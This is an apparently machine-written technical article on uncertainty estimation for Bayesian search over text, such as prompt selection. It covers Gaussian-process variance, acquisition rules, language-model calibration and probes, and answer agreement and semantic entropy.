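# Answer agreement and embedding distance as uncertainty estimates for search over text

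## What search over text needs from an uncertainty estimate

Some searches look for the best piece of text, such as a prompt for a language model, a scientific hypothesis or a written experimental procedure. The searcher learns how good a candidate is only by trying it, and when trials are slow or expensive, most candidates are never tried. The searcher must then use predictions to choose what to try next, and these are of limited use without some idea of how wrong they could be. A candidate with a middling predicted score may deserve a trial if the prediction is uncertain, but probably not if it is reliable. Language models can predict scores for texts, but the confidence estimates they give for those predictions are unreliable. Researchers have therefore turned to two substitutes: how much a model's repeated answers agree, and the distance between texts' numerical representations, or embeddings.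 Judging either substitute requires knowing how a search uses an uncertainty estimate.

Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection*, built pools of 250 candidate prompts by joining each of five instructions to each of 50 sets of worked examples. To score one prompt on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the searcher runs a language model with that prompt on 1,319 problems and computes the share of right answers. The unknown function that gives each prompt its score is called the objective. The evaluation budget is 25 such evaluations, or 32,975 calls to the model, while scoring the whole pool would take 329,750. The searcher therefore has to choose a good prompt after measuring only a tenth of them.

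### The loop

Bayesian optimization is the standard method for problems like this. It needs numerical inputs, so the searcher first converts each prompt into an embedding, a vector of numbers that a model assigns to a text. Schneider and colleagues used the language encoder BERT, which produces 768 numbers per text. Each prompt is then a point in a 768-dimensional space, so the searcher can calculate the distance between two prompts.

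Two further components do the work. A surrogate is a cheap model, fitted to the scores measured so far, that returns two numbers for any untested prompt x: a predicted score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for the error of that prediction. An acquisition function is a rule that combines the two into a single value, by which the searcher ranks what to try next. The loop, as Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, lays it out, runs as follows when applied to the pool of prompts:

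1. Score a few prompts spread over the pool. Schneider and colleagues drew ten at random.
2. Fit the surrogate to all scores measured so far.
3. Compute the acquisition function for the untested prompts and pick the one with the highest value. With only 250 candidates the searcher can simply compute it for all of them.
4. Score that prompt for real, add the result to the data and go back to step 2.
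5. When the budget runs out, return the best prompt found.

After the ten opening evaluations, 15 rounds remain. Every one of them depends on σ.

When there is no fixed pool, step 3 yields a promising point in the embedding space, which then has to be turned back into text. *Searching for Optimal Solutions with LLMs via Bayesian Optimization* (Agarwal, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2025) does this by showing a language model the earlier solutions whose embeddings are closest to that point and asking it for a new solution. The rest of the loop stays the same.

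Bayesian optimization dates back to work by Harold Kushner in 1964, and engineers used it for design problems long before anyone applied it to text. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov et al., 2026) describes a typical use in materials science, with 5 to 15 adjustable variables and trials that take days to weeks. According to Frazier, successful applications usually have no more than about 20 input dimensions and a budget of up to a few hundred evaluations. The prompt search has 768 dimensions and only 25 evaluations, so fitting the surrogate is a problem in itself.

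### The Gaussian process and its variance

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It treats the scores at any set of inputs as jointly normal, with correlations set by a kernel, a function that states how strongly the scores of two inputs should correlate. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = s² · exp( −|x − x′|² / 2ℓ² )

Here |x − x′| is the distance between the two embeddings, and s² is the variance of the scores before any evidence. The length scale, ℓ, sets how far apart two prompts must be before their scores count as unrelated. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of one length scale, 0.14 at two, and 0.01 at three.

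Suppose the searcher has scored n prompts and wants a prediction for an untested prompt x. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the chapter *Regression* of their textbook on Gaussian processes, derive the two quantities that the loop requires. With this kernel they are

μ(x) = cᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = s² − cᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ c

In these formulas, y is the column of n measured scores minus their prior average, which is added back to μ at the end. The column c holds the n kernel values between x and each evaluated prompt, and K is the n-by-n table of kernel values among the evaluated prompts. The noise variance τ² is the variance of a measured score around the true one. The identity matrix I places that noise only on the diagonal because measurement errors are independent. The raised T turns a column into a row, and the exponent −1 denotes a matrix inverse. The predicted score is a weighted sum of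 the measured scores. The variance of the prediction is s² minus an amount that grows as x gets closer to evaluated prompts.

The second formula does not contain the measured scores y, so once the searcher has fixed the kernel settings s, ℓ and τ, the variance depends on where the evaluated prompts lie and not on how they scored. The chapter *Gaussian Processes* in Garnett's textbook *Bayesian Optimization* shows this most simply for a single observation. If the observation has correlation ρ with the score at x, the standard deviation at x is multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), whatever the observed value. An observation with correlation 0.9 lowers a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.044, but one with correlation 0.5 lowers it only to 0.087, so evaluating a prompt only slightly reduces the uncertainty about moderately similar prompts.

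The Gaussian process returns the same σ whether two neighbouring prompts score 0.40 and 0.80 or both score 0.60. A human searcher would trust nearby predictions less in the first case, because the scores are erratic. The Gaussian process's σ measures distance from the evaluated inputs, in units of the length scale. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, point out that the rule "always test the most uncertain input" therefore ignores the observations, so a searcher who followed it could choose all 25 prompts before scoring any of them.

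The scores also affect the uncertainty indirectly, because searchers usually choose the kernel settings that make the measured scores most probable. A one-dimensional example from Rasmussen and Williams shows how much this choice matters. They generated data with a length scale of 1 and a noise level (standard deviation) of 0.1, then held the length scale at wrong values and refitted the other settings. With a length scale of 0.3, the estimated noise fell to 0.00005, and uncertainty rose steeply just beyond each data point. With a length scale of 3, the estimated noise rose to 0.89, and the model explained the same data as a slow trend under heavy noise. The data clearly favoured the correct settings in that example, but it is less clear that 25 scores in 768 dimensions would.

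### Turning uncertainty into a choice

Srinivas and colleagues explain why a search needs both μ and σ. Testing wherever σ is largest wastes evaluations on regions that have no prospect of holding the maximum. Testing wherever μ is largest is greedy too early and tends to get stuck on a local peak. Their remedy is the upper confidence bound, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation:

UCB(x) = μ(x) + κ · σ(x)

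The constant κ sets how much a prompt's uncertainty adds to its bound. Suppose κ = 2, and two untested prompts remain. Prompt A has a predicted score of 0.70 with σ = 0.02, and prompt B has a predicted score of 0.62 with σ = 0.10. A's bound is 0.74 and B's is 0.82, so the searcher tests B, although A has the higher predicted score. If the two standard deviations were swapped, A's bound would be 0.90 and B's would be 0.66, so the searcher would test A, even though the predicted scores are unchanged.

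The most widely used alternative is expected improvement. If f⁺ is the best score so far, then testing x gains f(x) − f⁺ when that difference is positive and nothing otherwise. Averaging this gain over the normal distribution that the surrogate assigns to f(x) gives

EI(x) = (μ(x) − f⁺) · Φ(z) + σ(x) · φ(z), with z = (μ(x) − f⁺) / σ(x)

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal. Expected improvement rises with μ and with σ, as the upper confidence bound does. Frazier's reason for rewarding σ applies to both rules: uncertain inputs tend to lie far from anything measured, and something much better than the current best may be sitting there.

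### Scale and ranking

An error in σ affects the two rules differently. The table below compares the rules on prompts A and B, with the best score so far at 0.70, and varies only the standard deviations. Each cell gives the value for A, the value for B, and the prompt the searcher would test.

| σ for A and B | UCB, κ = 2 | UCB, κ = 4 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.10 (correct) | 0.74, 0.82: B | 0.78, 1.02: B | 0.008, 0.012: B |
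| 0.01 and 0.05 (halved) | 0.72, 0.72: tie | 0.74, 0.82: B | 0.004, 0.001: A |
| 0.10 and 0.02 (swapped) | 0.90, 0.66: A | 1.10, 0.70: A | 0.040, 0.000: A |

If a surrogate's standard deviations are all half their true size, doubling κ gives exactly the upper confidence bounds that the true values would give, because the rule uses σ only in the product κσ. Adding the same amount to every σ doesn't change the choice either, since it raises every candidate's score equally. Expected improvement in its standard form has no parameter that rescales σ in this way. Halving the standard deviations changes its choice from B to A, and the searcher would have to correct σ itself to get B back.

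Changing κ cannot correct for swapped standard deviations. With the correct values, B wins for every κ above 1. With the swapped values, A has both the higher mean and the higher σ, so B cannot win for any positive κ. If the standard deviations are in the right order but their spacing is distorted, a κ that works for one pair of candidates may rank the next pair wrongly. A surrogate that is overconfident early in the search and underconfident later would also need a different κ each round.

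An uncertainty estimate can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. For numerical predictions, it means that about 80 percent of the true scores fall inside the 80 percent intervals. Discrimination is how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its scale. For a surrogate, it means that larger values of σ go with larger errors. An estimate that gives every prompt the same σ may be perfectly calibrated on average, but the searcher can't use it to decide where to explore.

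Foldager, Hansen and colleagues (2023) tested how much calibration matters in practice in *On the role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*. They ran a thousand searches per surrogate on benchmark functions with 1 to 10 inputs, using expected improvement. In one experiment they multiplied the surrogate's standard deviation, σ, by a constant between 0.01 and 100 throughout the search, which changes calibration but not the ranking of the standard deviations. Results were only slightly worse with small distortions but much worse with large ones. At equal calibration error, overconfident surrogates found better optima than underconfident ones. The Gaussian process was best calibrated with σ somewhat enlarged, but it found its best optima with σ unchanged.

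They also tried recalibration, which adjusts the predicted intervals to fit the observed errors. This reduced the Gaussian process's calibration error from 0.017 to 0.012. Total regret, the accumulated shortfall from the true optimum, rose from 6.8 to 8.9, but that change is well within the spread between runs. *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023), however, reports benchmark searches in which a Gaussian process recalibrated at every step reached lower minima, sometimes in fewer steps, though the averages cover only five runs.

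Foldager and colleagues suspect that small samples cause recalibration to fail, and their argument also applies to the prompt search. Even with a perfectly calibrated surrogate, the share of 25 measured scores that falls below its predicted 80th percentiles has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25), or 8 percentage points. Any share from 64 to 96 percent is within two standard deviations and would be unremarkable, so a searcher with 25 scores can hardly tell a good scale from a mediocre one and may well adjust it in the wrong direction. Their formula also assumes that samples are independent, and those collected in a search are not.

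Theory helps only modestly in choosing κ. Srinivas and colleagues proved that the upper confidence bound approaches the optimum if κ grows slowly from round to round. For 250 candidates and a guarantee that holds with probability 0.9, their formula gives a κ of about 4.1 in the first round and 5.4 in the twenty-fifth. But the proof for this case assumes that the objective is drawn from a Gaussian process whose kernel the searcher already knows, so σ is correctly scaled from the start.

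### Three quantities called uncertainty

So far, σ has meant ignorance about the score of an untested input. Work on language models often uses "uncertainty" to mean something else, which causes a lot of confusion.

Most of that work concerns the chance that an answer is correct. Nguyen-Hien, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, observe that researchers mostly measure a model's total uncertainty and then check it against the correctness of responses. The implied use is to decide whether to accept an answer. That is sensible for a question-answering system, but a search needs an estimate of how much more testing would reveal. A prompt that gets exactly half of the 1,319 problems right has an even chance of solving the next one. But the standard error of its score is only about 1.4 percentage points, so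 testing it again would teach the searcher very little.

Ignorance about a score is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more evidence can reduce. Yu and colleagues use the term for the high variance that a surrogate assigns where data are scarce. Exploration needs this kind of uncertainty because a trial is worth running when it could change what the searcher believes about the best available prompt, which it can do only if there is uncertainty it can remove.

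Noise in measuring a score is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains no matter how much one knows about the input. A language model that samples its answers will not get the same problems right on every run, so the same prompt can score 0.69 on one run and 0.71 on the next. The surrogate must account for this noise, which enters the formulas as τ², so that one lucky measurement does not shift its predictions too far. But the search should not choose a prompt for further trials because its measurements are noisy. Garnett distinguishes the variance of the true score at x, which is σ², from the variance of the next noisy measurement, which is σ² + τ².

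Suppose a searcher doesn't separate uncertainty about a prompt's true score from scatter in its measurements. One prompt has had many short, noisy tests, so its true score is known to within 0.01, although single measurements scatter by 0.10. Another prompt is untested, with σ = 0.08 for its true score and a measurement scatter of only 0.02. The combined standard deviations are about 0.10 and 0.08. If the predicted scores are equal, the searcher would choose the first prompt for its larger combined uncertainty, even though there is almost nothing left to learn about it.

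The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on which experiments are possible. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, which counts as random until someone can measure the coin's physical state. Similarly, when scores are noisy, the result of a single run stays random, but a search that allows several runs per prompt can reduce the uncertainty about each prompt's average score.

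### Where the two substitutes stand

An uncertainty estimate for search should reflect how little is known about the scores of untested candidates, exclude measurement noise, and shrink as the search tests similar candidates. Most importantly, it should put the candidates in roughly the right order. Its absolute scale matters less, at least when the search uses an upper confidence bound.

Agreement between repeated answers, or their variance when they are numbers, takes little computation and no evaluations of the objective. It directly measures how much a model's outputs vary, which might track the chance of a correct answer, the model's ignorance, or neither. Agarwal and colleagues call uncertainty estimates built from a language model's own samples "unprincipled". Defenders reply with evidence that answers are more often right when samples agree. Critics point to errors that a model repeats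 in every sample, and they doubt that the variance of sampled predictions falls where it should when new scores arrive.

Embedding distance has the stronger theoretical justification, since a Gaussian process turns it into the quantity that exploration needs. (Some researchers also use embeddings to measure how widely repeated answers are spread, which is closer to agreement.) But this justification holds only if the searcher can find suitable kernel settings from a few dozen scores and if texts that lie close together have similar scores, and neither is safe to assume. Schneider and colleagues ran an ordinary Gaussian process on the BERT embeddings of whole prompts, across ten tasks and three language models. Its final normalized test error was 0.211, compared with 0.214 for random search, on a scale where the best prompt in the pool scores 0 and the worst scores 1. A variant with adjusted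 prior assumptions about the kernel reached 0.185, so at least part of the problem was how the model was fitted. Agarwal and colleagues found that their embedding-based search beat its rivals at guessing hidden words and designing molecules but lost to a simple greedy method at writing programs. They think the likely cause is that embeddings of code fail to separate programs that differ by a few characters but behave quite differently.

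If answer agreement and embedding distance both depend this much on the task, it might be better to build a new uncertainty estimate for each task, provided that a search with a budget of 25 evaluations can spare any for this.

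## Why a language model's own confidence is unreliable

A searcher who uses a language model to predict how well an untested prompt will score could use the model's own confidence in that prediction. The searcher can measure this confidence directly by computing the probability of the model's output, asking the model for a percentage, or asking it whether its answer is right and checking how much probability it gives to "true". Researchers have mostly tested these methods on questions with a known answer, so the evidence concerns the chance that an answer is correct rather than the σ of a predicted score.

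### Three readings of confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the question and the tokens before it (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*). This product measures how likely the model is to write exactly that string. It shrinks as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60 and forty give 0.13, though the longer answer may be just as correct.

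The probability a model gives an answer also depends on wording, because strings such as "10 cents" and "$0.10" mean the same thing but have separate probabilities. Suppose a model is told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and is asked what the ball costs. The correct answer is 5 cents, and a common wrong answer is 10 cents. The model writes "5 cents" with probability 0.24, "$0.05" with 0.20 and "The ball costs 5 cents" with 0.16, while "10 cents" has 0.30 and "$0.10" has 0.10. The correct answer has a total probability of 0.60 and the wrong one 0.40, but the most probable single string is "10 cents". A search that uses only the probability of the string "5 cents" gets 0.24, less than half of what the model assigns to that answer.

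Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by labelling each possible answer with a letter, so that each answer is a single token. A searcher could do the same for predicted scores by labelling score ranges with letters, but not for open-ended text such as a hypothesis.

The second reading, verbalized confidence, needs only a request for a percentage, but the model generates that percentage as text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that training on text teaches a model how people sound when they are sure, but not how often such people are right. Stated confidences also tend to cluster, and a searcher can't rank candidates that have the same number. When Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) put trivia questions to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*,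 more than 80 percent of its stated confidences fell into two bands, around 85 and 95 percent. A stated confidence may not be mainly about correctness either. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes experiments in which stated confidence predicted whether a model would answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

Kadavath and colleagues introduced the third reading, which they call P(True). The model first proposes an answer. A new prompt then shows the question with that answer and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false, and the probability the model assigns to "(A)" is its confidence. This avoids the wording problem because the model now judges a single claim. However, the gap in knowledge that led the model to a wrong answer may also lead it to judge that answer true. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly near 50 percent.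 Adding examples improved it, and on short-answer tasks, so did listing five of the model's own sampled answers for comparison.

A model's confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models identical answers, placed either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's. P(True) was on average 0.16 higher when the answer was in the model's turn, and the stated percentage was 18 points higher. Because the answers were identical, their correctness cannot explain either difference.

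### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, acc_b is the share of right answers in the bin and conf_b is its average confidence. Suppose a model answers 20 questions and states one of three confidences each time:

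| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.090 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.235, so the model's confidence is off by 23.5 percentage points on average.

ECE does not measure discrimination. The model above got 12 of 20 questions right, so it would have had an ECE of zero if it had stated a confidence of 0.60 every time. Researchers measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. The answers in the table have an AUROC of 0.60, a little better than chance.

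### What post-training does

Kadavath and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters that had only been pre-trained, which means trained to predict the next token of a large body of text. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, and calibration improved with size. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than the average answer. However, replacing the last multiple-choice option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

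A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that the pre-trained GPT-4 was also well calibrated on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. It also reported that post-training, the further training that turns such a model into an assistant, made calibration significantly worse.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for why pre-trained models tend to be well calibrated and post-trained models often are not. Pre-training penalizes a model for giving low probability to the text that actually follows. If answers the model gives a 70 percent probability are right only 60 percent of the time, moving some probability away from them would reduce the penalty, and long training should have found such an easy improvement. Post-training often rewards answers that people prefer or that a checker accepts,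 and those rewards don't push the model's probabilities to match its accuracy. One step of the argument is rigorously proved and the others are plausible conjectures, but it predicts the results fairly well. In more than 650 evaluations, nearly all pre-trained models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters, while many post-trained ones were overconfident. Among three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, the pre-trained version and the one further trained only to imitate example answers were better calibrated than the one also trained on preferences between answers.

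Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared all three readings before and after post-training, using MMLU questions. These are the average ECEs over their six models:

| Reading | Pre-trained | Post-trained, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Average accuracy rose from 68 to 73 percent over the same comparison, even though the models became much worse at indicating when they were wrong. The lower two rows look worse partly because the researchers asked about each of the four options in turn, and three of the four are always wrong. Still, an average error of 61 points means the models stated high confidence in almost any option the researchers presented as the model's answer.

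### Reasoning models and recent results

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, tend to state their confidence more accurately. Yoon and colleagues compared six of them with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions, and the reasoning models did better in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, GLM-4 had an ECE of 0.084 and an AUROC of 0.675, while its reasoning version had an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.777. The gain seems to come from the reasoning itself, because calibration improved steadily as the chain went on and got worse when the researchers removed passages in which the model backtracked or considered alternatives.

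However, the training that produces reasoning models can make their calibration worse. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. Its average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of its calibration error due to overconfidence grew from 0.312 to 0.362. They prove that, unless something in training preserves variety, such a reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on a single correct response, so nothing keeps its confidence low on problems it gets wrong. This result and the earlier finding can both be true, because reasoning gives a model more evidence about its answer, while a reward for correctness alone raises its confidence regardless of that evidence.

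The reliability of stated confidence varies widely among commercial models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and scored their stated probabilities by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25 percent would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105, but five models scored worse than random guessing would. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort and 0.117 at its standard setting. Newer models are not reliably better. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98 percent confidence but was right about 82 percent of the time, though Fable 5 was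 close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find.

These tests measure a model's confidence in answers it has already produced. A searcher needs predictions about things nobody has tried, and the closest test of those is in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures that, by its own estimate, it had at least a 50 percent chance of resolving, and to give a probability for each. For the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, the average stated probability was 0.617, but the model resolved only nine (10.3 percent). Its expected calibration error was 0.513.

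The AUROC, however, was 0.714. The 17 conjectures with a stated probability of at least 0.75 included four of the nine successes, while a random 17 would include about two on average. A searcher could use such a ranking even though the probabilities were far too high, since a rule such as the upper confidence bound can tolerate a wrong scale. But with only nine successes, the error on the AUROC is about 0.10 by a standard approximation, and some of the solved conjectures shared a single argument, so the true value could be anywhere from barely useful to very good.

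### What recalibration and probes recover

The best argument for using a model's own confidence is that it contains the needed information, which only has to be extracted better. The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores for the possible tokens by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that a constant of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of a post-trained model on three evaluations. With that constant, a P(True) of 0.98 becomes 0.83. Choosing the constant normally takes labelled examples, but *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports a method that uses a small pre-trained model as a guide instead. The method cut GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2 to 7.0 percent. When there are only two options, as with P(True), temperature scaling leaves the order of the answers unchanged,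 so it improves calibration but not discrimination.

A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that predicts from a model's hidden states (the vectors of numbers it computes while processing text) whether an answer is right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) fitted one to a model that forecasts events. The model's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the probe. Forecasts the model stated at 0.93 came true 70 percent of the time. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that probes beat stated confidence in all three domains it tested.

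Training can also make a model's stated confidence reflect this information. Ma and colleagues rewarded the answer and the stated confidence separately, which reduced the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128 while keeping the accuracy gains of ordinary reinforcement learning. So the overconfidence of current models results from how developers train them and need not be permanent.

For a search, though, the benefit may be smaller than these figures suggest, because a searcher most needs good ranking. In the forecasting study, the probe halved the calibration error but ranked forecasts no better, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758 for the stated confidence.

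### Access and labels

Temperature scaling requires token probabilities, which providers of commercial models often restrict, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues note. A probe requires hidden states, so in practice the searcher needs a model with downloadable weights. Yoon and colleagues add that such methods are often specific to one model, so the searcher must refit them after switching to another.

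Probes also need many labels. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) fitted probes to hidden states from 3,000 trivia questions with known answers. Trivia labels are easy to get, but in the prompt search of Schneider and colleagues, checking one predicted score requires running the prompt on 1,319 problems. Three thousand such checks would take nearly four million model calls, and the pool contains only 250 prompts.

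The alternative is to train the probe on a task where labels are easy to get and hope it works on others. Kadavath and colleagues did something similar when they fine-tuned a 52-billion-parameter model on trivia to predict, before answering, whether it would get a question right. The AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.62 on GSM8K and 0.61 on a passage-completion task. Adding the passage task to the training raised its AUROC to 0.85. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that when probes trained on factual questions were applied to mathematics problems, their ranking carried over but their probability scale did not. A searcher with an open-weight model might therefore get a usable ranking from a probe trained on another task, but would have few evaluations left to check whether it works on the task at hand.

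Most searchers can only send a model text and read the text that comes back. They can ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, which takes one query but has the problems described above. They can also ask the same question many times. The share of sampled answers with a given meaning estimates the total probability of that meaning over all its wordings, so repeated sampling solves the "5 cents" problem without token probabilities or labels. It does not by itself remove the effects of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues found many post-trained models overconfident when they measured confidence this way, from 50 samples per question.

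Uncertainty estimates based on embeddings do not rely on the language model's own confidence. A Gaussian process derives its uncertainty from where the evaluated texts lie in embedding space. The searcher can compute the embeddings with a separate, freely available model, even if the model that writes the candidates is proprietary.

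## The case for agreement between repeated answers

A model that has learned the answer to a question should give it nearly every time. A model that hasn't learned it must guess, and its guesses will probably differ. If so, the more a model's repeated answers agree, the more likely it is to have learned the answer.

### From majority voting to semantic entropy

The idea first became popular as a way of getting better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models reason step by step, sampled 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K to 74.4 percent, from 56.5 percent for a single solution built from the most probable token at each step. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before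 the end. The single solution put the stops 40 miles apart, while two of the sampled solutions reached the correct 25 miles through different reasoning. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on a final answer more often than mistaken ones do.

"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" also reports that the share of samples matching the winning answer was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggests using this share as an uncertainty estimate. PaLM's own probabilities were much less informative. After adjustment for length, they were similar across its solutions, and weighting the votes by them gave 74.1 percent accuracy, no better than counting each vote equally.

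Counting agreement requires a way to decide when two answers match, which is easy for numbers but not for free text. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) groups answers with the same meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, a measure called semantic entropy. On trivia questions and questions about a passage, semantic entropy predicted accuracy better than comparable measures, including P(True). Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues applied it to detecting hallucinations in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. The method requires five to ten answers per question, according to *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026).

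### Computing the estimates

Suppose a searcher samples M answers to one question, and n_c of them fall into group c. Agreement is the share of the largest group:

A = max n_c / M

Discrete semantic entropy also takes the smaller groups into account:

H = − Σ (n_c / M) · ln(n_c / M)

For numerical answers a₁ to a_M with mean ā, the corresponding measure is the sampling variance:

v = Σ (a_i − ā)² / (M − 1)

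Kuhn and colleagues originally summed the model's probabilities for the answers in each group. The discrete version counts the answers instead, so it works without token probabilities.

The grouping rule is mutual entailment: two answers mean the same thing if a reader could infer each from the other. One direction isn't enough. "April 1912" entails "1912", but "1912" does not entail "April 1912". The procedure takes the answers one at a time:

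1. The first answer starts a group.
2. The next answer is paired with one member of an existing group, and the question is put in front of both, because a bare "Paris" entails nothing by itself.
3. A small language model trained to recognize entailment judges the pair in both directions. If it finds entailment both ways, the answer joins that group.
4. If no existing group fits, the answer starts a new one.

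Kuhn and colleagues checked the classifier against 300 answers they had labelled by hand. It was right 92.7 percent of the time on trivia and 95.5 percent on questions about a passage.

A chemist asks a model ten times which solvent will give the highest yield in a reaction. Seven answers mean ethanol, two mean methanol and one means acetone, so agreement is 0.7. The entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23, or about 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With ten answers, entropy ranges from 0 when they all match to 2.30 when they all differ. The two measures can rank questions differently. Agreement is 0.7 for both a split of 7 and 3 and a split of 7, 1, 1 and 1, but entropy is 0.61 for the first and 0.94 for the second.

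If the chemist instead asks five times for the predicted yield of one procedure and gets 0.62, 0.65, 0.70, 0.66 and 0.62, the sampling variance is 0.0011 and the standard deviation is 0.033. The chemist could use the standard deviation as σ in an acquisition function, but this calculation doesn't show whether it would behave like σ during a search.

Implementations of semantic entropy need checking for how they weight the groups. *Semantic Uncertainty* prints an estimator that averages −ln p over the groups, giving each group equal weight. If counts replace probabilities in that formula, a 9–1 split scores 1.20 and a 5–5 split scores 0.69, so nearly unanimous answers appear more uncertain than evenly divided ones. The formula above gives 0.33 and 0.69 for the same splits.

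Semantic entropy may also measure the wrong kind of uncertainty for exploration, which needs epistemic uncertainty. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) criticizes the original version for lacking a proper theoretical grounding and derives it as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, here the randomness of meaning in one fixed model's output. Kuhn and colleagues deliberately left out epistemic uncertainty because it is hard to estimate for very large models. The two kinds may still rise and fall together when a question has a single right answer, since ignorance is then the most obvious reason for the meaning to vary. When many answers are good, aleatoric uncertainty can be high even if epistemic uncertainty is low, because a model that could name 20 promising solvents might name a different one each time. A searcher who wants to use agreement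 should therefore ask for the score of a particular candidate, not for a good candidate.

### Sampling error and cost

Ten samples measure agreement only roughly. The standard error is approximately

√( A(1 − A) / M )

which is 0.14 for an agreement of 0.7 and ten samples. Fifty samples reduce it to 0.06. Suppose the model's true rates of agreement on two candidates are 0.7 and 0.6. With ten samples each, the searcher would put them in the wrong order about a third of the time, and with fifty about one time in seven.

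Small samples also make answers look more unanimous than they are, because agreement is measured as the share of samples that give whichever answer was most common in that set. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, its true agreement is 0.5, but the agreement measured from ten samples will average 0.62.

These errors matter more when a search covers thousands of candidates, because it picks out the extremes. If 5,000 candidates all had a true agreement of 0.7, about 140 would produce ten matching answers by chance. Wang and colleagues found that five or ten solutions bring most of the gain from voting, and Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 answers are often enough for semantic entropy. Both studies used averages over many questions, which are less affected by noise in individual estimates than a search is.

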